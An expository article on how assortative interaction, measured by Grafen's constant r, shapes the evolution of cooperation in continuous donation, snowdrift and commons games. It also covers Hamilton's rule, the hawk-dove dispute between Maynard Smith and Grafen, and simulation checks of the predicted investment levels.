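# Assortative interaction and the evolution of cooperation in continuous-strategy social dilemmas

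## What is a continuous-strategy social dilemma, and what is assortment?

Two neighbours share a snow-covered driveway, and each must decide how long to shovel. A minute of work clears the way for both but tires only the one who does it, so each has a reason to stop sooner than is best for the pair. If both stop early, both end up worse off than if they had kept going. This is a social dilemma, a game in which evolution or self-interest leads to an outcome that leaves everyone worse off than another available one. The best-known social dilemmas offer only two moves, to cooperate or to defect, but the neighbours choose an amount. A strategy that is an amount, such as minutes of work or tonnes of fish, is called a continuous strategy.

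Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators. It usually starts by assuming random mixing, in which each individual's partner is drawn at random from the whole population. Under assortment, individuals meet others with their own strategy more often than they would by chance. For example, hard workers tend to work with other hard workers and idlers with other idlers, which changes the payoff to each strategy. Measuring this effect requires a definition of the games, a method for predicting how strategies evolve, and the result under random mixing as a baseline.

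### Three games

Let π(x, y) be the payoff to an individual with strategy x that meets a partner with strategy y. Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, interpret this payoff as a change in the expected number of offspring or, where behaviour spreads by imitation, as utility. They study three continuous two-player games. In each, the benefit B and the cost C start at zero and rise with the amount.

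In the continuous donation game, an investment helps only the partner:

π(x, y) = B(y) − C(x).

Grooming among baboons is the example that Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2007), uses. One animal grooms the other for a time x and receives grooming for a time y, so its own effort enters its payoff only as a cost. (Real baboons take turns within a session, which lets them respond to a partner who stops. The game has no such responses, and each player's amount is fixed.)

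In the continuous snowdrift game, an investment helps both players, and the investor alone pays for it:

π(x, y) = B(x + y) − C(x).

The neighbours' driveway fits this form, as do yeast cells, which secrete an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell. Any nearby cell can use the resulting food, whether or not it made the enzyme, but a cell surrounded by non-producers may still do better to make some enzyme than to starve.

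In the continuous commons game, x is a level of consumption. The consumer keeps the benefit, and the cost of the total falls on both:

π(x, y) = B(x) − C(x + y).

The standard example is two boats sharing one fishing ground. In this game, cooperation means choosing a small x, which is easy to forget when comparing results across the games.

### Where small changes lead

The method for continuous strategies goes by the name of adaptive dynamics. It starts with a population in which everyone uses the same strategy x, the resident strategy, and asks what happens to a few individuals who use a slightly different one, y, the mutant strategy. While mutants are rare and mixing is random, practically every partner a mutant meets is a resident. The mutant therefore earns π(y, x), and the residents, who also meet residents, earn π(x, x). The difference is the invasion fitness, which is the growth rate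 of the rare mutant:

φ(y) = π(y, x) − π(x, x).

A mutant spreads if its invasion fitness, its payoff minus that of the residents, is positive. Take a snowdrift game from Hauert's chapter, with B(z) = 7z − 1.5z² and C(x) = 4.6x − x², where investments lie between 0 and 1. When everyone invests 0.2, each earns 1.68. A mutant that invests 0.3 among them earns 1.835, so its invasion fitness is 0.155 and it takes over.

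The selection gradient is the slope of invasion fitness at the resident strategy, and it gives the direction in which small mutations move the population:

D(x) = ∂φ(y)/∂y, taken at y = x.

In the example, D(x) = 2.4 − 4x. D(x) is positive when investment is low, so investment rises, and negative when investment is high, so investment falls.

A singular strategy x\* is one at which the gradient vanishes and directional change stops:

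D(x\*) = 0.

The example has one, at x\* = 0.6. Whether a population ever gets there is another matter. A singular strategy is convergence stable if small evolutionary steps lead towards it from both sides, which requires the gradient to change from positive to negative as x increases:

D′(x\*) < 0.

Here D′ is −4, so the population evolves to 0.6. If D′ were positive, 0.6 would be a repeller, and populations starting above or below it would evolve further away.

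What happens after arrival depends on whether mutants can still gain. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare mutant can invade once everyone uses it. For nearby mutants the test is that invasion fitness has a peak at x\*:

∂²φ(y)/∂y² < 0, taken at y = x = x\*.

In the example, a mutant with strategy y in a population at 0.6 has invasion fitness −0.5(y − 0.6)². This is negative for every y other than 0.6, so the population stays at 0.6.

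One might expect convergence stability to guarantee this. It does not, because a mutant's fitness depends on what the residents do, and the whole fitness curve shifts as the residents move. A population can climb steadily towards a point which, by the time it gets there, has become the bottom of a valley. Mutants on both sides then invade, and the population splits into two strategies that move apart. This is evolutionary branching, and it occurs where

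D′(x\*) < 0 but ∂²φ(y)/∂y² > 0, taken at y = x = x\*.

Another of Hauert's snowdrift games, with B(z) = 6z − 1.4z² and C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x², also has a singular strategy at 0.6 on which the population converges. But the invasion fitness of a mutant with strategy y at that point is +0.2(y − 0.6)², so mutants at 0.5 and 0.7 each gain 0.002.

The method relies on the idealised assumptions that mutations are small, that they are rare enough for the population to settle between them, and that the population is large. Henriques, Ito and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification*, cite earlier findings that small populations can fail to branch because chance fluctuations in numbers swamp the weak selection at the branching point. This is plausible, given fitness differences of the order of 0.002.

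### The baseline: what random mixing produces

In the donation game the outcome does not depend on the shape of the curves at all. A mutant receives exactly what a resident receives, B(x), because both meet residents. The benefits cancel, and only the costs remain:

φ(y) = C(x) − C(y), and D(x) = −C′(x).

Since costs rise with investment, the selection gradient is negative everywhere and investment falls to zero. Suppose each unit of investment costs 1 and gives the partner 3. If everyone invests 1, each individual earns 2. A mutant that invests 0.9 earns 2.1 and takes over, then one that invests 0.8 replaces it, and so on until nobody invests and everybody earns nothing. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) explain in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that the trait affects its carrier's costs but never its benefits, so selection does not maintain investment.

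The snowdrift game is less bleak, since an investor gets something back. Its selection gradient is

D(x) = B′(2x) − C′(x),

so investment stops changing where the marginal benefit to the investor equals the marginal cost. The level that would be best for everyone, if all adopted it, solves 2B′(2x) = C′(x) instead. The factor of 2 is there because each extra unit of investment benefits two people. Selection under random mixing takes no account of the partner's half, and this omission is the source of the dilemma.

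The damage varies a good deal with the cost and benefit functions. Doebeli and Hauert simulated populations of 10,000 individuals with five sets of quadratic functions. About one offspring in a hundred mutated, typically by 0.005. The table gives their functions and outcomes. The payoffs are calculated from the functions, and the last column gives the investment that would be best for everyone if all made it.

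| B(z) | C(x) | Outcome under random mixing | Average payoff there | Best common investment (payoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7z − 1.5z² | 8x − x² | Falls to 0 | 0 | 0.60 (1.80) |
| 7z − 1.5z² | 4.6x − x² | Settles at 0.6 | 3.84 | 0.94 (4.42) |
| 6z − 1.4z² | 4.56x − 1.6x² | Reaches 0.6, then splits towards 0 and 1 | 2.69 | 0.93 (3.46) |
| 3.4z − 0.5z² | 4x − 1.5x² | Falls to 0 from below 0.6, rises to 1 from above | 0 or 2.30 | 1 (2.30) |
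| 7z − 1.5z² | 2x − x² | Rises to 1 | 7.00 | 1 (7.00) |

With a cost of 2x − x², evolution takes the population to the best common level, so that game is not a social dilemma by the definition above, although its payoff formula has the same form as the others'. With a cost of 8x − x², the snowdrift game behaves just like the donation game.

The case in which the population splits has attracted the most attention. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback showed in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (2004) that an initially uniform population can evolve into a mix of individuals who invest heavily and others who invest very little. Doebeli and Hauert call this the "Tragedy of the Commune", in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone ends up equally selfish.

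In the game from the table, the split lowers the average payoff. The two branches end at investments of 0 and 1, and they balance when about 59 per cent of the population invests fully. Both types then earn 2.69 on average, less than the 3.02 everyone earned when the whole population invested 0.6. Their average payoffs must be equal at this balance, because otherwise one type would still be becoming more common. The inequality is in how much they contribute and what they earn in single encounters. When a full investor meets a non-investor, the full investor earns 1.64 and the non-investor earns 4.60.

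With quadratic functions, a population splits only if benefits and costs both level off and the cost curve bends more sharply than the benefit curve, but less than twice as sharply. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, report that two separate groups can also merge. Suppose the singular strategy is both convergence stable and an ESS, and the population begins as a mixture of full contributors and non-contributors. Small mutations then bring the two groups towards each other, or one of them dies out on the way, and the population ends at the intermediate level. A mixture that is stable in a two-strategy game may therefore be an artefact of excluding intermediate strategies.

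The commons game mirrors the snowdrift game. Its gradient is

D(x) = B′(x) − C′(2x),

while the best common level solves B′(x) = 2C′(2x). This time the neglected half is the cost to the partner, and the result is overconsumption. Iyer and Killingback use a benefit that accelerates and then levels off, together with an accelerating cost. One instance of their functions is B(x) = x + 2x² − (4/3)x³ and C(z) = z². Under random mixing consumption settles at 0.5 and stays there. The best common level is about 0.21, at which each player earns 0.11. At 0.5 each earns −0.17, which is worse than if neither had touched the resource. If the coefficient 4/3 is replaced by anything below 1/3, benefits level off much later, the singular strategy moves above 1, and the population branches into heavy and light consumers, provided that consumption can go that high.

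### Assortment and the number r

All of these results assume that a rare mutant meets only residents. Iyer and Killingback relax this assumption with a rule from the biologist Alan Grafen, in which an individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population with probability 1 − r. The probability r is the degree of assortment.

The chance of meeting one's own type is greater than r, because the random draw can also turn up one's own type. If a fraction p of the population uses some strategy, an individual with that strategy meets another user of it with probability r + (1 − r)p, while everyone else meets one with probability (1 − r)p. The difference is r for any value of p, so r measures how much more likely users of a strategy are than others to meet a user of it. For example, if r = 0.25 and p = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.325 and 0.075.

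For a mutant so rare that p is practically zero, a random partner is a resident. The mutant's average payoff is therefore

rπ(y, y) + (1 − r)π(y, x).

Residents still earn π(x, x), and invasion fitness becomes

φ(y) = rπ(y, y) + (1 − r)π(y, x) − π(x, x).

When r = 0, the formula reduces to the one for random mixing. The definitions of the gradient, the singular strategy, the ESS and branching are the same with assortment as under random mixing.

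A donation game in which each unit of investment costs the investor 1 and gives the partner 3 shows the effect of assortment. If everyone invests 1, a mutant that invests nothing earns 3 under random mixing, while the residents earn 2, so it spreads. With r = 0.5, half of its encounters are with other non-investors and bring it nothing, so it averages 1.5 and dies out. If instead nobody invests, a mutant that invests 1 earns 2 when it meets its own type and −1 when it meets a resident. It averages 0.5 at r = 0.5, which beats the residents' zero, but −0.4 at r = 0.2, where it fails. The threshold between these two values of r is an instance of Hamilton's rule, the biologist W. D. Hamilton's condition for the spread of costly help.

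"Own type" here means exactly the same strategy, so a mutant that invests 0.71 does not meet its own type when it meets a resident that invests 0.70. This is one reason to distinguish assortment from homophily and relatedness. Homophily is a tendency to associate with similar others. It can produce assortment, but people who pair up by age or language assort by investment only if investment happens to vary with age or language. Relatedness is the genetic similarity of interacting individuals measured against the population average, and it produces assortment in strategies only to the extent that relatives inherit the same strategy.

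Iyer and Killingback have a good reason for studying r without asking what produces it, since an outcome that follows from assortment alone can be expected under many different mechanisms that produce assortment. The argument is only as strong as the match between the mechanism and Grafen's rule, which assigns the same constant r to every strategy, common or rare, generous or not, and leaves out cases in which individuals meet their own type less often than chance. Iyer and Killingback note that including such cases in a continuous game would require specifying the assortment of each strategy separately. Nor can one assume that a given population structure acts like a fixed positive r. Doebeli and Hauert report that in the two-strategy snowdrift game, placing individuals on a grid where they meet only their neighbours usually lowers the share of cooperators, whereas in Iyer and Killingback's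 analysis of the same game, a higher r always raises it until everyone cooperates.

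## What does Hamilton's rule say, and why did Grafen correct its use in games?

The exact value of r above which costly help spreads is easiest to find in a donation game with only two strategies. Cooperators pay a cost c and give their partner a benefit b, while defectors do neither. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, each type earns on average b times its chance of meeting a cooperator under Grafen's rule, less any cost:

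cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

defector: b(1 − r)p

Subtract the defector's payoff from the cooperator's, and every term containing p cancels. Cooperators do better if

rb > c.

Under Hamilton's rule, cooperation spreads if rb > c, where b is the benefit of receiving help and c is the cost of giving it. Cooperators receive help more often than defectors do, by a margin of r, so the extra help is worth rb. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation spreads if r is greater than 1/3.

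Since p has dropped out, cooperators that can spread when rare keep spreading until everyone cooperates, provided that r stays constant. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, give the change in p over one generation as

Δp = (rb − c) · p(1 − p)/w̄,

where w̄ is average fitness, counting one offspring for everybody before the game's payoffs. Suppose that a tenth of the population cooperates, with b = 3 and c = 1. At r = 0.5 the share of cooperators rises to 13.75 per cent in the next generation, and at r = 0.2 it falls to 7 per cent.

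### From kinship to resemblance

In W. D. Hamilton's 1964 theory, r measured kinship as the probability that two individuals share a gene through a common ancestor. Without inbreeding, it is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half siblings and 1/8 for cousins. An act with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 would therefore spread if it helped full siblings but not half siblings.

Hamilton's papers also describe inclusive fitness, the quantity that evolved individuals should appear to maximise. It is the number of an individual's own offspring, minus those due to the help of others, plus the effects of its own actions on others, each weighted by r. In the donation game, a cooperator's inclusive fitness is −c + rb and a defector's is 0, so the cooperator's is again higher when rb > c.

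In 1970 Hamilton gave the theory a different basis. As Frank (1998) explains in *Foundations of Social Evolution*, Hamilton showed that the effects of selection depend on how statistically similar social partners are now, whether or not that similarity comes from genealogy.

Hamilton restated the theory again in 1975, in a paper called *Innate social aptitudes of man*, using an equation due to the geneticist George Price. An article of the same name, Discover's *Innate social aptitudes of man*, reports that Hamilton privately considered Price's formalism simpler and more general than the earlier derivations. For a trait that offspring inherit perfectly, Price's equation sets w̄Δp equal to the covariance between fitness and the trait. In the donation game, score a cooperator as 1 and a defector as 0. An individual's fitness is then

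1 − c × (own score) + b × (partner's score).

The covariance of this with the individual's own score is −c times the variance of the scores, plus b times the covariance between partners' scores. If r is the covariance between partners divided by the variance, the total is (rb − c) times the variance, and Hamilton's rule follows. The calculation doesn't involve family ties. Cooperators might end up together because they are siblings, recognise one another or like the same habitat, and Hamilton noted in 1975 that the reason doesn't affect the result.

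The economist Theodore Bergstrom (2003), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls this r the index of assortativity. It is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, minus the probability that a defector meets a cooperator. The index applies equally to strategies that children inherit genetically and those they pick up culturally.

A piece of bookkeeping connects the index to Grafen's rule for who meets whom. Every encounter between a cooperator and a defector is also an encounter between a defector and a cooperator. So if P is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator, and Q the probability that a defector does,

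p(1 − P) = (1 − p)Q.

Substituting r = P − Q into this equation gives Q = (1 − r)p and P = r + (1 − r)p, the probabilities from the derivation above. Any population with two types therefore satisfies Grafen's rule at any given moment, for some value of r. The substantive assumption is that r stays constant as p changes, which is impossible if r is negative. For example, if r were −0.25 and fewer than a fifth of the population cooperated, P would be negative.

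A positive index of assortativity also need not stay constant. Bergstrom (2012), in *Models of Assortative Matching*, distinguishes the constant-index model, which corresponds to the geneticist Sewall Wright's coefficient of inbreeding, from one in which individuals meet at random but are more likely to pair with their own type.

### The hawk-dove game between relatives

Hamilton's theory predates the use of game theory in biology by almost ten years. It deals with a special kind of interaction, such as the donation game, in which the benefit of receiving help does not depend on whether the recipient also helps. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, calls such games additive. Many interactions between relatives are not additive, and in the 1970s biologists wanted to know how relatedness affects those.

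The test case was the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove backs down if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each. With V = 2 and C = 4, a hawk earns −1 against a hawk and 2 against a dove, while a dove earns 0 against a hawk and 1 against a dove. Under random mixing the population settles at half hawks, where everyone averages 0.5. If everyone played dove, everyone would earn 1, so the game is a social dilemma. In the continuous version, the strategy is the probability of playing hawk.

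In 1978 the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a method for such games between relatives: add r times the partner's payoff to one's own, then look for the evolutionarily stable strategy of the game with these new payoffs. In symbols, an individual that plays x against y scores

π(x, y) + rπ(y, x).

This closely follows Hamilton's 1964 definition, except that the score still includes help received. Okasha and Martens show that the extra term is harmless in the donation game, where it adds the same amount to the scores of cooperators and defectors.

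Grafen objected in 1979 that the method ignores how strategies are distributed across encounters. If relatives tend to share a strategy, a hawk meets hawks more often than a dove does. The correct payoff to a rare strategy x in a population playing y is then

rπ(x, x) + (1 − r)π(x, y),

which is the mutant's average payoff from the analysis of assortment, with the letters swapped. Grafen blamed the mistake on reasoning in terms of "fitness", and thought that counting genes would have been less confusing.

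The table gives the hawk-dove payoffs for r = 1/4 under each method. Its last row gives the share of hawks at which hawks and doves do equally well.

| Encounter | Own payoff | Own payoff plus r × partner's | Grafen's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk against hawk | −1 | −1.25 | −1 |
| Hawk against dove | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Dove against hawk | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Dove against dove | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Share of hawks at balance | 1/2 | 0.3 | 1/6 |

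Suppose first that every animal is either a hawk for life or a dove for life, and that its offspring are the same. The stable share of hawks is

V/C − r/(1 − r) = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

At this share, hawks and doves earn the same. A hawk meets a hawk with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 3/8, so it earns 3/8 × (−1) + 5/8 × 2 = 7/8. A dove meets a hawk with probability 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8, earning 0, and otherwise earns 1, so it also averages 7/8. The balance is stable because doves do better when hawks are more common than this, and hawks do better when they are rarer. At the added-payoff method's answer of 0.3, hawks earn 0.575 and doves 0.775, so the share of hawks would keep falling.

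Now suppose that every animal plays hawk with some probability, and that this probability evolves. With V = 2 and C = 4, an animal that plays hawk with probability x against one that does so with probability y earns

π(x, y) = 1 + x − y − 2xy.

The stable probability is now

V(1 − r)/[C(1 + r)] = (2 × 0.75)/(4 × 1.25) = 0.3.

Substitution confirms that playing hawk with probability 0.3 is stable. Residents that do so earn 0.82. A rare mutant that plays hawk with probability y meets its own type a quarter of the time, earning 1 − 2y², and otherwise meets residents, earning 0.7 + 0.4y. Its average payoff minus 0.82 is −0.5(y − 0.3)², which is negative for every y except 0.3, including pure hawk and pure dove. So the added-payoff method gives the right number here, and Grafen remarked that it "amazingly happens to give the correct answer".

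More assortment also affects the two kinds of population differently. Lifelong hawks disappear once r reaches V/(V + C), which is 1/3 here. At the same r, animals whose probability of playing hawk evolves still play it a quarter of the time, and they stop entirely only at r = 1.

### Why the answers differ

The gap arises when individuals meet their own type. A lifelong hawk then always fights and earns −1, whereas two doves would have earned 1 each. Two mixers who each play hawk 30 per cent of the time fight in only 9 per cent of their encounters, and playing hawk slightly more often raises that figure only slightly.

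Switching from dove to hawk lowers a lifelong hawk's payoff by 2 in each encounter with its own type. A mixer that plays hawk 30 per cent of the time loses 1.2 per unit of extra hawkishness in such encounters. In random encounters, where the population also plays hawk 30 per cent of the time, extra hawkishness gains both of them 0.4 per unit. Random encounters make up 75 per cent of the total, so each gains 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 on average. Encounters with their own type make up the other 25 per cent, so the mixer loses 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which cancels its gain, while the lifelong hawk loses 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, more than it gains.

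The size of the error in the added-payoff method can be written down for any symmetric two-player game. Take a mutant y among residents x, and work out its advantage over the residents by Grafen's method and by the added-payoff method. Grafen's figure minus the other is

r[π(y, y) − π(y, x) − π(x, y) + π(x, x)].

In the donation game the bracket is zero, so nobody working on additive games had noticed a problem. In this hawk-dove game it is −2(y − x)². At r = 1/4, the error is 0.00005 for a mutant that plays hawk one percentage point more often than the residents. For a mutant that always plays hawk among residents that always play dove, the error is 0.5, so the mutant's advantage appears to be 0.75 when it is really 0.25. The error therefore vanishes to first order when a continuous strategy changes slightly, but not when a mutant jumps from one discrete strategy to another.

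The added-payoff method can still fail for some continuous strategies. For example, two partners might each choose left or right and earn 1 each if they match, in a population where everyone chooses by tossing a fair coin. By the added-payoff method, no mutant does better than the residents, so coin-tossing appears to be an equilibrium. But a mutant that always goes left always matches its own type. At r = 1/4 it earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, compared with the residents' 0.5, so it invades.

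In their reply, also in 1979, W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted Grafen's argument. They named his measure personal fitness and explained that it counts the help an individual receives from its relatives, whereas inclusive fitness counts the help it gives them. They also treated the case in which individuals can mix between any number of pure strategies. Bergstrom's proof of their result shows that every equilibrium with a true mixture under personal fitness is also an equilibrium under inclusive fitness, but not the other way round. The coin-tossers, for example, are in equilibrium only under the added-payoff method.

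Day and Taylor (1998), in *Unifying Genetic and Game Theoretic Models of Kin Selection for Continuous Traits*, found much the same for continuous traits in general. Adding r times the partner's payoff correctly locates the singular strategies and identifies which are convergence stable, but can misidentify which are evolutionarily stable. The old method therefore predicts where a population will evolve to, but Grafen's is needed to determine whether it stays there or splits.

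### Does the correction hold for real genes?

Grafen's argument treats individuals as clones, each producing copies of itself in proportion to its payoff. Bergstrom checked whether the formula also holds for animals with two parents. Suppose a new dominant gene makes its carriers play y where everyone else plays x. While the gene is rare, almost every carrier has one copy, inherited from one parent, and the other parent has none. A full sibling of the carrier has an even chance of inheriting the same gene and so playing y. The carrier's expected payoff is therefore ½π(y, y) + ½π(y, x), which is Grafen's formula with r = 1/2. If siblings share a mother but share a father only with probability s, r becomes 1/4 + s/4. For a rare dominant gene, then, the relatedness of siblings is the probability that a carrier's sibling is also a carrier.

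Bergstrom expresses the two methods as maxims. Inclusive fitness corresponds to valuing a relative's payoff r times as much as one's own, and Grafen's measure corresponds to acting as if the relative will copy one's action with probability r. Bergstrom calls the second maxim "semi-Kantian" because with r = 1 it becomes a common reading of Kant's principle of acting only as one could will everyone to act. The maxims lead to the same behaviour in the donation game but not in the coin-tossing population, where merely caring about a partner gives no reason to prefer left to right, but the chance that the partner will copy one's choice gives good reason to pick a side.

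Grafen's correction has an exception when siblings interact as older and younger and unlinked genes control behaviour in the two roles. A mutation that changes how older siblings behave then has no effect in younger ones, even those that carry it. A mutant older sibling therefore never meets its own new behaviour, the bracket in the error formula does not apply, and Bergstrom finds that inclusive fitness gives the correct equilibria. If a single gene governs both roles, Grafen's measure, extended to the two roles, is correct again. The choice between the methods thus depends partly on whether a mutation can change behaviour in both roles at once, which is an empirical question.

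The issue remained open after the quick agreement of 1979. In *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, Grafen (2006) proved that natural selection leads organisms to act as if maximising inclusive fitness, but only when the effects of social actions are additive and fitness does not depend on how common a strategy is. The hawk-dove game violates both conditions. Grafen acknowledged that biologists had still not settled how to define inclusive fitness in such cases. The dispute over how generally Hamilton's rule holds is largely about non-additive payoffs.

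## How much cooperation does a given degree of assortment support?

When a strategy evolves in small steps, Grafen's method and the added-payoff method predict the same direction of change, so one formula gives the level of cooperation that a constant degree of assortment supports.

### The selection gradient under assortment

Suppose a rare mutant invests slightly more than the residents do. Let π₁ be the effect of a small extra investment on the investor's own payoff, per unit invested, and π₂ its effect on the partner's payoff. (In calculus, π₁ and π₂ are the slopes of π(x, y) in its first and second arguments, at y = x.) With probability 1 − r the mutant meets a resident, and since only the mutant has raised its investment, its payoff changes by π₁. With probability r it meets its own type. Both partners have then raised their investment, and the mutant's payoff changes by π₁ + π₂. The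 average of the two is the selection gradient:

D(x) = (1 − r)π₁ + r(π₁ + π₂) = π₁ + rπ₂.

Under random mixing r is zero, and the effect on the partner drops out. With assortment it counts at a discount of r.

This is Hamilton's rule at the margin. If a little extra investment lowers the investor's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, then π₁ = −c and π₂ = b, and investment rises where rb > c. Unlike in the two-strategy game, b and c can change as investment rises, so the rule may hold for the first units of investment and fail for later ones. The population settles at the investment level where the rule stops holding.

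Taylor and Frank (1996), in *How to Make a Kin Selection Model*, reached the same formula by a route that also works for groups. They wrote an individual's fitness as a function W(y, z) of its own trait y and the average trait z of its neighbours, and asked how W changes with the gene that affects the trait. Strictly speaking, the neighbours' trait is not a function of the individual's gene. But neighbours who are relatives tend to carry the same gene, so their trait rises with it on average, and the slope of that statistical relationship can stand in for the missing derivative. Relative to the slope for the individual's own trait, it is the relatedness R, and the gradient becomes

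∂W/∂y + R·∂W/∂z.

One of their examples is a commons game inside a primitive cell, where copies of a self-replicating molecule compete for resources. A replicator with competitiveness y gets a share y/z of what its cell has, but competition also uses resources up, leaving 1 − cz. The stable level of competition satisfies

cy\* = 1 − R.

Competition therefore wastes a fraction 1 − R of the resources, and average fitness is R. R counts the replicator itself as a member of its group, so ten unrelated replicators have an R of 0.1 and waste nine tenths of the resources. Taylor and Frank point out that parasites sharing a host face the same trade-off, since the faster each one grows, the more it damages the host they all feed on.

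For pairs, Day and Taylor confirmed the equilibrium condition π₁ + rπ₂ = 0 with an explicit genetic model. By that model and by Taylor and Frank's method alike, an equilibrium is convergence stable if

D′(x) = π₁₁ + (1 + r)π₁₂ + rπ₂₂ < 0,

with double subscripts for second derivatives. Both conditions hold for organisms with one parent or two, given the right definition of relatedness.

### Investment in the donation game

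In the donation game, a small extra investment costs the investor C′(x) and gives the partner B′(x), so

D(x) = rB′(x) − C′(x).

Take B(x) = 2x − x² and C(x) = x², with investments between 0 and 1. Each further unit helps the partner less and costs the investor more. The gradient is 2r(1 − x) − 2x, which is zero at

x\* = r/(1 + r).

With r = 1/4, the population settles at an investment of 0.2. If everybody invests x, everybody earns 2x − 2x², which peaks at 0.5 when x = 0.5. At an investment of 0.2 everybody earns 0.32, or 64 per cent of that maximum, whereas under random mixing they would earn nothing.

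Neither free riders nor more generous mutants can invade this population. A mutant that invests nothing receives 0.36 from each resident it meets, but a quarter of its partners also invest nothing, so it averages 0.27. A mutant that invests 0.5 receives 0.75 in a quarter of its encounters and 0.36 in the rest, loses 0.25 to its own investment, and averages 0.21. In general, a mutant that invests y averages 1.25(y − 0.2)² less than the residents.

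For any r, the population's payoff falls short of the best payoff by the fraction

[(1 − r)/(1 + r)]².

Because the shortfall is a square, it shrinks quickly at first, to 36 per cent at r = 1/4 and 11 per cent at r = 1/2. Half siblings could thus achieve nearly two thirds of the gain from full cooperation in this game, and full siblings nearly nine tenths.

Cooperation starts here with any positive r, however small. At zero investment the marginal cost C′(0) is zero, while the marginal benefit B′(0) is 2, so the first unit costs nothing at the margin and even a tiny chance of meeting one's own type pays for it. More generally, investment can rise from zero if

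r > C′(0)/B′(0).

Iyer and Killingback defend their curves on the grounds that benefits often level off and that accelerating quadratic costs describe many real cases well. But a quadratic cost can also include a linear term, which changes the result. With C(x) = 0.2x + x², each unit of investment costs an extra 0.2, and cooperation starts only if r exceeds 0.1. At r = 1/4, investment then settles at 0.12, and the payoff is 46 per cent of the maximum possible.

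If costs and benefits are both linear, C(x) = cx and B(x) = bx, the selection gradient is rb − c at every level of investment. Investment therefore rises to the maximum if r is even slightly above c/b and falls to zero if r is even slightly below it. A small change in assortment that takes r across c/b can move the population from one extreme to the other, but a change that doesn't cross c/b has no effect on the final level of investment.

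Sometimes the outcome depends on where the population starts. This happens when cooperation becomes easier as investment rises, for instance because the first steps cost most. Let B(x) = 2x and C(x) = x − 0.4x², again with investments between 0 and 1. The gradient is

D(x) = 2r − 1 + 0.8x,

which increases with x, so the singular strategy is a repeller. At r = 1/4 it lies at 0.625. Populations that start above this level evolve to full investment and earn 1.4 each, while those that start below it evolve to zero and earn nothing. Raising r to 0.4 moves the repeller down to 0.25, and above r = 0.5 every population reaches full investment. Below r = 0.1 none does. For values in between, assortment can preserve cooperation that already exists but cannot start it from nothing in small steps.

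### Equilibrium levels in the snowdrift and commons games

In the snowdrift game, the effect on oneself is π₁ = B′(2x) − C′(x), and the effect on the partner is π₂ = B′(2x). Adding r times the second to the first gives

D(x) = (1 + r)B′(2x) − C′(x).

In the commons game, where x is consumption, π₁ = B′(x) − C′(2x) and π₂ = −C′(2x). The gradient is

D(x) = B′(x) − (1 + r)C′(2x).

The table applies these formulas to three examples: the donation game with B = 2x − x² and C = x², the snowdrift game with B = 7z − 1.5z² and C = 4.6x − x², and the commons game with B = x + 2x² − (4/3)x³ and C = z². Each cell gives the level at which the population settles and, in brackets, the payoff everyone then earns.

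| r | Donation: investment | Snowdrift: investment | Commons: consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | 0.60 (3.84) | 0.50 (−0.17) |
| 1/4 | 0.20 (0.32) | 0.75 (4.25) | 0.39 (0.01) |
| 1/2 | 0.33 (0.44) | 0.84 (4.37) | 0.31 (0.08) |
| 1 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.94 (4.42) | 0.21 (0.11) |

At r = 1/4, each population recovers between 60 and 70 per cent of what it loses under random mixing, and at r = 1/2 about 90 per cent. In the commons, r = 1/4 is just enough for the users to break even. Recovery can be smaller with other payoff functions. In the snowdrift game with the higher cost C = 8x − x², investment can rise from zero only if (1 + r) × 7 exceeds 8, so r must be above 1/7. At r = 1/4 everybody invests 0.14 and earns 0.73, only 40 per cent of the best payoff of 1.80.

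The last row of the table gives the socially best levels. At r = 1 the snowdrift population stops changing where 2B′(2x) = C′(x), and the commons population where B′(x) = 2C′(2x), which are the conditions for the best common level in each game. This happens because, in any game where everybody meets only their own type, a mutant with strategy y earns π(y, y), which is what everybody would earn if they all adopted y. The gradient is then π₁ + π₂, the slope of the common payoff, so the population evolves in the direction that raises that payoff.

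This is only a first-order condition, so it can also hold at a minimum or a lower peak of the common payoff. If the common payoff has several peaks, evolution by small steps takes the population up the slope it starts on, even with complete assortment. Complete assortment is an extreme case, found among clones that interact only with one another. At every r below 1, selection gives less weight to the effect on the partner than to the effect on oneself, and the population stops short of the optimum.

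### Do simulated populations reach these levels?

Iyer and Killingback tested the formulas by simulating 10,000 individuals that all began with the same strategy. In each generation the program made 10,000 draws of two individuals. Each of the two played one game, against its own type with probability r and otherwise against a random member of the population. The first individual then copied the second's strategy with probability

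1/(1 + e^(−β(P₂ − P₁))),

where P₁ and P₂ are their payoffs and β, the strength of selection, was 1. Under this rule, known as Fermi updating, an individual copies an equally successful one half the time, one that earned 1 more 73 per cent of the time, and one that earned 0.01 more 50.25 per cent of the time. One copy in a hundred mutated, typically by 0.005. Since each comparison rested on a single game, luck played a large part in who copied whom.

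Investment nevertheless ended up close to the predicted levels. In the donation game with B = 2x − x² and C = x², investment started at 0.1 and settled near r/(1 + r) across the whole range of r. With linear costs and benefits and c/b = 0.26, investment jumped from zero to the maximum as r passed 0.26. A second updating rule gave qualitatively the same results.

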